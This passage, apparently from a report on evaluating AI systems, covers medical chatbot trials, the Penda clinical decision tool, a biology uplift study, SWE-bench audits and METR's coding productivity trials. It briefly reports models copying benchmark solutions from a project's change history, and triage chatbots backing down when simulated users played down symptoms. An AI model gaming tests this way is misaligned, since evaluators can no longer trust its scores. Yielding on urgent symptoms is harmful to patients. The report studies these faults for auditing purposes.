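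Simulated patients may report too many symptoms and resemble each other too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people's answers to questionnaires, including a standard one for depression. Two real people with the same total score can have very different problems, such as one who can't sleep or eat and another who feels hopeless. The simulated patients spread the same total over more symptoms and differed less from one another, and larger models did not fix this. The study covered psychiatric symptoms, but some users of a chatbot for any illness will mention one symptom and forget the rest.

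Simulated users are still a cheap way to find faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test medical triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model trained for medicine. They correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but were prone to back down when the simulated user played down the symptoms, for example by saying the bleeding had "basically stopped". A developer can fix such a fault without knowing how common it is. Satisfaction scores might never reveal it, because people tend to like being told they don't need to go to hospital.

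### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and models from late 2026 are far more capable. None of the three was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and none had the background instructions that a finished product usually has. The participants were acting out a script, so people who are really ill may behave differently.

Some later evidence suggests that the problem persists. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. It classed 33% to 48% of the conversations about symptoms or care as high-risk, and found that 52% to 62% of users in each country had received at least one high-risk response. The share of users depends on how often people ask. If a fifth of conversations were high-risk, someone who had four conversations would have a 59% chance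 of at least one being high-risk.

In the same study, the high-risk rate rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of the countries. The rise is weaker evidence that the models got worse, because nobody assigned users to models at random. People may have brought harder questions to newer models as their trust in them grew.

Artificial test formats can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated an earlier triage test that had made models choose between options A, B, C and D. When the models instead received messages like those a patient might write, the accuracy of five newer models rose by 6.4 percentage points. A second experiment with 60 cases did not support the claim that natural conversation generally helps, so testers have to measure the effect of the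 format each time.

Better design can help the people who use a medical chatbot as well as improve its answers. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. To prepare for a doctor's appointment, some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one that led them through set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and their users more often felt prepared. But preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to make one, and participants answered the survey right after the chat, before seeing a doctor.

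### Testing the person and the system together

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how much a system changes what its user can do. In simplified form:

$$U = C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}}$$

Here C is how well people do a task, with or without the system. For naming conditions in the Oxford trial, U was 34.5 − 47.0, or −12.5 percentage points at best. The calculation does not include the models' own score of 94.9%. Mondal and Bhardwaj would also retest people later without the system and report each group's results separately, to avoid the other mistakes they found in their 28 cases.

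A hospital or health service can measure U by recruiting people who will use the product and randomly giving it to half of them. It should score the decisions people make and save the conversations to see where they went wrong. If the model never named the right condition, the developer needs to improve the model or get it to ask better questions. If the model named it but the user chose something else, the developer needs to change how the product presents its answer.

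### AI Consult in Nairobi

Some users are clinicians. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford trial, but the clinical officers knew what to examine and write down.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the AI tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

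In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. These are large benefits, but about half of visits with AI Consult still involved a treatment error.

The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

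### Training and interface changes

Penda's first version of the tool, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, checking the notes when the clinician finished filling in a section. Its designers had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge a serious warning.

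The tool still had little effect at first. In the first month, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not display. Staff who watched clinicians found that the tool had slowed down once many people were using it. During this period, a baby with low oxygen levels died after the tool had repeatedly recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

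Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The same model therefore seems to have become more useful after Penda changed the software and training around it. However, the study can't separate the effects of speed and coaching, and the uncertainty ranges for the two error reductions overlap.

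Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the responses and barely changed among those who couldn't. But the clinicians who could see the responses had longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others.

### Did fewer errors help patients?

Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and could easily have been due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

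Patients' reports are also a poor guide to whether they received the right treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. Some people may have been pleased to leave with medicine.

A second randomised trial used a stricter measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

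After adjusting for clinic and clinician, however, the researchers estimated about five *fewer* failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The estimate could change direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If a clinic like that sees sicker people, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool helps.

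The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the trial did not establish a benefit, and the model may be useless. But if it prevented five of the roughly 20 failures per 1,000 patients, that would be a quarter of all failures, and at a running cost of four cents per patient it would be a very good purchase.

As in the first study, experts rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. This time clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may still have been applying what they had learned from the warnings.

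Some benefits would not have shown up within 14 days. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart. She heard a murmur that she said she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

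"No significant difference" is even easier to misread in studies of whether AI could help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped beginners with laboratory skills that have both medical and dangerous uses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

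Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not estimate the size of any effect precisely. The results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

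Other measurements suggested that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

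The trial suggests that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But models have since improved a great deal, and people have had more practice using them, so the result doesn't set an upper limit on what a novice could do with AI in late 2026.

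## SWE-bench Verified and how a benchmark is audited

Trials with real users take months, so companies that sell AI coding tools mostly advertise benchmark scores. From 2024 to early 2026, their standard figure was the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI, which had created the set with the original benchmark's developers, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. By then several groups had audited the benchmark, examining its tasks, answers, scoring and possible leaks to find out what the scores meant.

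### How a bug report becomes a test item

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, keep public lists of bug reports and feature requests, which are called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a set of code changes called a patch, and often adds tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 submissions from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the submissions where the fix made at least one failing test pass. The remaining 2,294 became the benchmark's tasks. According to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 850 of them come from the web framework Django.

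A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch without seeing the tests. The patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the ones that used to succeed still do. A pass shows that the new code does what those tests check, but not that it is readable or follows the project's conventions.

SWE-bench was more realistic than most of the 445 benchmarks in the 2025 review described earlier, because its tasks came from work programmers had already done. But those programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, often after discussing it with colleagues, not to grade other people's solutions.

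### The 2024 screening

One issue reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model's patch had to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 Verified tasks from the rest.

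OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from easier tasks. Faulty tasks had cut the model's measured ability by about half. Judging by the two scores, GPT-4o also solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, so the screening probably removed some usable ones, as OpenAI expected.

### From 1.96% to 80.9%

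In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. By August 2024 the top score was 20%. On SWE-bench Verified the record reached 74.9% in 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. These scores also depend on the software that runs the model. On an easier subset, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% with different software.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how the scores spread from launch announcements to sales presentations and the trade press, which reported them as proof that products were ready for business. A survey of 100 chief information officers found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. In Ganhotra's hypothetical example, an engineering director sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the product. The benchmark's tasks all come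 from public Python projects, and fewer than 10% would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a product would handle a long job in a company's private code.

### Experts re-check the items

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

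In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one task load a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The description for one task covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check the fixes for three.

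The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may contain faults too. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model can fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The record was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure progress.

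An audit of only the tasks that models fail finds mainly the faults that lower scores. To find tests that accept wrong answers, auditors also have to look at tasks that models pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI's statement, did this for the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Its author used Claude to help examine 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supplied one. In another, the tests had been copied from a version of the software that still contained a bug, so only a wrong answer could pass.

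### Can the model recite the answer?

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches, while another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, returned details of the description and the exact fix, including the line numbers.

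These examples prove that some tasks leaked, but OpenAI did not say how many. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count them by revealing each task's description to a model piece by piece and recording what it added from memory. They report clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for each model, though models recalled the actual fix or tests in far fewer (upwards of 18%).

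Some of the weaker signs of memorisation may reflect general knowledge. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, 2025) tested whether models could name the file that needed changing from the issue alone. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that they succeeded up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks outside the benchmark. Models can therefore often guess the file without having seen the task, so the evidence of memorisation is the gap between the two figures.

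### Older, newer and disguised tasks

A model can't have memorised a task that did not exist when it was trained, so one test for memorisation is to compare its scores on older and newer tasks. Jimenez and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Claude 2, which solved 4.87% of tasks from before that year and 4.23% of later ones when told which files to edit. Both scores were too low for the comparison to show much. In 2026, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. The gap suggests memorisation, but the newer tasks may simply be harder.

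Chen and colleagues disguised the code to separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. They renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered and rewrote some sections, and reworded the issue. They checked that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 72.8% to 66.8%. On the 110 newer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's score did not change, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks much harder.

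That last comparison is weak because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the model's score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference small enough to be lost in random variation. The disguise also removes the benefit of knowing Django well, which is a legitimate skill in a programmer. But a company whose code has never been public gets no benefit from that knowledge, so the disguised score is more useful to that company.

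### Reading transcripts for shortcuts

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, from its coding index in June 2026. Some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. A copied fix passes the tests, so auditors can catch it only by reading the commands the model ran. Another benchmark gave models internet access, so its paper, *SWE Atlas* (2026), reports a search of the logs for such lookups and recommends switching off internet access in future.

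Sometimes the task contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check of successful SWE-bench patches, 32.67% of which were for tasks where the issue or its comments already gave the solution. Bug reporters sometimes suggest a fix, so such tasks are realistic, but they mostly test whether a model can follow a suggestion.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to judge AI-written patches. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches.

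The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

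Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others were rejected because they broke different parts of the software or did not fix the bug, so passing them was an error in the benchmark's grading.

The size of the gap is uncertain. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the gap makes METR's finding that AI tools slowed some developers down in early 2025 a little less surprising.

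METR also found less evidence of unfairly strict tests than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The results may differ because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample included patches from weaker models, which often fail because their code is wrong. With only 27 issues, the true share with a valid patch could also be as high as 19%.

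### How far off a score can be

These faults push a score in both directions. Let s be the score, r the share of tasks whose tests can reject correct code, a the share whose tests can accept wrong code, and l the share that leaked. If no task has more than one of these problems, the share T that the model can really solve lies in the range

$$s - a - l \le T \le s + r$$

with any limit below 0% or above 100% cut off there. Take a model that passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Auditors find 50 tasks with overly strict tests (10%), 20 with lenient tests (4%) and 100 that leaked (20%):

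$$80\% - 4\% - 20\% = 56\% \le T \le 80\% + 10\% = 90\%$$

The lower limit assumes that the model passed every leaked or leniently tested task only because of the fault. The upper limit assumes that it solved all 50 strictly tested tasks but got no credit for them.

More checks can narrow the range. Suppose the model passed all 100 leaked tasks but fails 15 of them once the code is disguised, which takes 3 points off its score. Engineers then read its patches for the 50 strictly tested tasks and find that 30 were correct, which adds 6 points. The true rate is now between 79% and 83%, depending on how many incorrect patches the lenient tests accepted. The original 80% is about right, but only because the errors nearly cancelled out.

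Leaks may not affect rival models equally. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which models build whole programs, measured how much of their code matched the public originals in runs of 12 tokens (words, symbols or parts of them). For three Claude models, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models didn't match that much on any task. Matching code doesn't prove that a model would otherwise have failed, but because leaks can help some models more than others, a small difference in scores is poor evidence of which model is better.

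### Coding ability still grew

The audits don't justify dismissing the gains in coding, although Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use OpenAI's audit to argue against treating rising scores as evidence of growing general abilities. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the code in its familiar form, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% in 2026 with the code disguised. Memorised names and file layouts can't easily explain that doubling. Many of the faults OpenAI found had also been lowering scores.

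Other measurements also show that models improved. METR's maintainers accepted more patches from newer models, although acceptance may have risen more slowly than test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a common scale, so that no single test determined the trend. The best models' general ability rose steadily, by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 each year.

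### The replacements in late 2026

OpenAI's first choice to replace SWE-bench Verified was SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% has passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks removed.

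Rapid gains can also come from training on similar tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough to be a benchmark. They propose adding open-world evaluations, which are close studies of a few long, real jobs.

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent the faults that auditors found in older ones. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 tasks, and the developers kept 76 of them secret. Before using a task, the developers confirmed that the reference solution got full marks and unchanged code got none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with deliberately lazy, deceptive or alternative solutions that the grader must score correctly. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues recommended this kind of check in their 2025 Agentic Benchmark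 Checklist, after finding that a well-known customer service benchmark counted empty replies as successes.

In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores can't be compared with the 80.9% from SWE-bench Verified. The typical reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines of code, compared with an average of 33 in the original SWE-bench.

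Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 38.8%, with GPT-6 Astra second. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1, which scored 46.5%. Real-SWE has ten tasks, so replacing one could change a score by ten points.

Keeping a test's tasks secret makes leaks less likely, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE. According to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it had been vetted. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from internal tests, come with the results of an audit, a list of any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't state, the checks for leaks, and a second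 score on the cleanest tasks. A buyer with its own engineers can also build a small private test from changes those engineers have already made to its code, and have them review the patches that pass.

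## A randomised trial of AI coding tools

A coding tool can pass a benchmark, and even write code that a project's maintainers would accept, without saving programmers any time, because the programmers still have to explain the task, check the result and fix its mistakes. In 2025 METR measured the net effect on experienced programmers in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

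### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers regularly contributed to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, mostly jobs of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip for each task determined whether the developer could use AI on it.

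When a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The participants completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Allowing AI unexpectedly made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

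| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

METR collected the forecasts before anyone knew the result and offered the outside experts money for accuracy. If it had asked afterwards, some of them would probably have remembered being more sceptical than they were.

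The developers' estimate after the trial is more troubling. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken 80. A manager who asked them whether the tool had helped would have got the wrong answer, despite their hours of first-hand experience.

### Why METR randomised tasks instead of people

METR randomised tasks rather than developers, which gave it 246 random assignments instead of 16 and let it compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. If it had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one group might have contained faster people or easier projects. With so few developers, that difference could have obscured the effect of AI.

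Many studies count lines of code or pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review. A programmer with AI can increase both without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. METR's trial also avoided this problem by listing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long each one took.

### From task times to a percentage

Some tasks are much bigger than others, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. They fitted the equation

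$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon, \qquad S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The constants α, β and δ are estimated from the data. S is the percentage change in time due to AI. Logarithms compare times by their ratio, so 10 extra minutes count for more on a short task than on a long one.

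Four invented tasks show how this works, with times in minutes:

| Task | AI | Forecast without AI | Actual time | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allowed | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| B | allowed | 50 | 80 | 1.60 |
| C | forbidden | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| D | forbidden | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |

The tasks with AI took 85 minutes on average and the others 57.5, which makes AI look 48% slower. But the AI tasks were also bigger. If times rise in proportion to forecasts (δ = 1), the right comparison is between the typical ratios in the last column:

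$$\frac{\sqrt{0.90 \times 1.60}}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 1.25}} = \frac{1.2}{1.0} = 1.2$$

so AI made the work 20% slower. The same adjustment mattered in the real trial. The raw averages showed tasks taking 34% longer with AI, but by chance the coin had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, which developers expected to take 116 minutes without it, compared with 106 for the rest. The adjusted figure is 19%.

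### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn against relying on any single comparison, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

The five factors fit together fairly well. The developers knew their projects so thoroughly that they had little to learn from AI, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what the developers knew about them was not written down, so the AI could not use it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They were also too optimistic about AI, which helps explain why they kept using a tool they were free to ignore.

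The developers were too optimistic about the average effect of AI but partly right about where it would help more. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the biggest savings.

Several mundane explanations for the slowdown failed. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% when based on the developers' own time reports, so misreported hours can't explain it. Developers used AI in only 3 of 54 checked recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. The slowdown was still 21% after excluding all developers who had left assigned tasks unfinished.

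The developers may have given up some speed for comfort. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A slower but less tiring tool may be worth having, but a company that bought it to finish projects sooner would be disappointed.

### How far the result reaches

The trial had only sixteen developers, and Becker and colleagues' main interval allows for variation between tasks but not for which developers happened to sign up. Allowing for both made the interval somewhat wider, and because its lower limit was a slowdown of only 2%, a little widening would be enough to include no effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that effects differ between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. If so, repeat trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the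 probability that the average effect is a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. Although the trial is good evidence that AI slowed these developers on these tasks, it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

The result is also harder to generalise because the developers already knew the code they were working on. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the same tools may help a lot when someone is starting a new project or working in code they have never seen.

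Critics also objected that the developers lacked practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including his tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. So we can't tell from the data whether long practice helps.

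The tools were among the best available in early 2025, but the result says nothing about later ones.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

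Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

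This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six still take 100 minutes and four take 40, so AI saves 24% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers seven tasks, and AI appears to save only 9%.

The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The 2025 trial partly supports this, because developers there ranked their tasks by AI's benefit roughly correctly, even though they misjudged the average effect. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, including one who finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were too easy, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up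 is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

A trial in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning which model they used. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the pilot covers a single task and measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI.

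### Trials that found gains

Earlier experiments had mostly favoured AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, wrote a simple JavaScript web server 56% faster than those without it. The task was small, self-contained and similar to a lot of public code that the model had probably learned from, which made it very different from fixing a bug in a million-line project.

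*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three larger experiments inside companies, covering 4,867 developers. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced people. These results don't contradict METR's, because the developers were different and the experiments counted output that a programmer can inflate by splitting up work.

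*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up agents such as Claude Code in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted through the four months of the study. The agents were not assigned at random, so the keenest engineers may have been about to speed up anyway. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no gain, as they should have. They also found that Microsoft's own tool brought more than twice the gain of Claude Code, a result that calls for some caution because all three researchers work for Microsoft.

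### More code, but how much more software?

Writing code is only one stage of making software. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, four for coding and six for planning, review and testing. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes eight hours and the team can finish 25% more features, not twice as many. If reviewers need an extra hour to check the AI's code, the gain falls to 11%.

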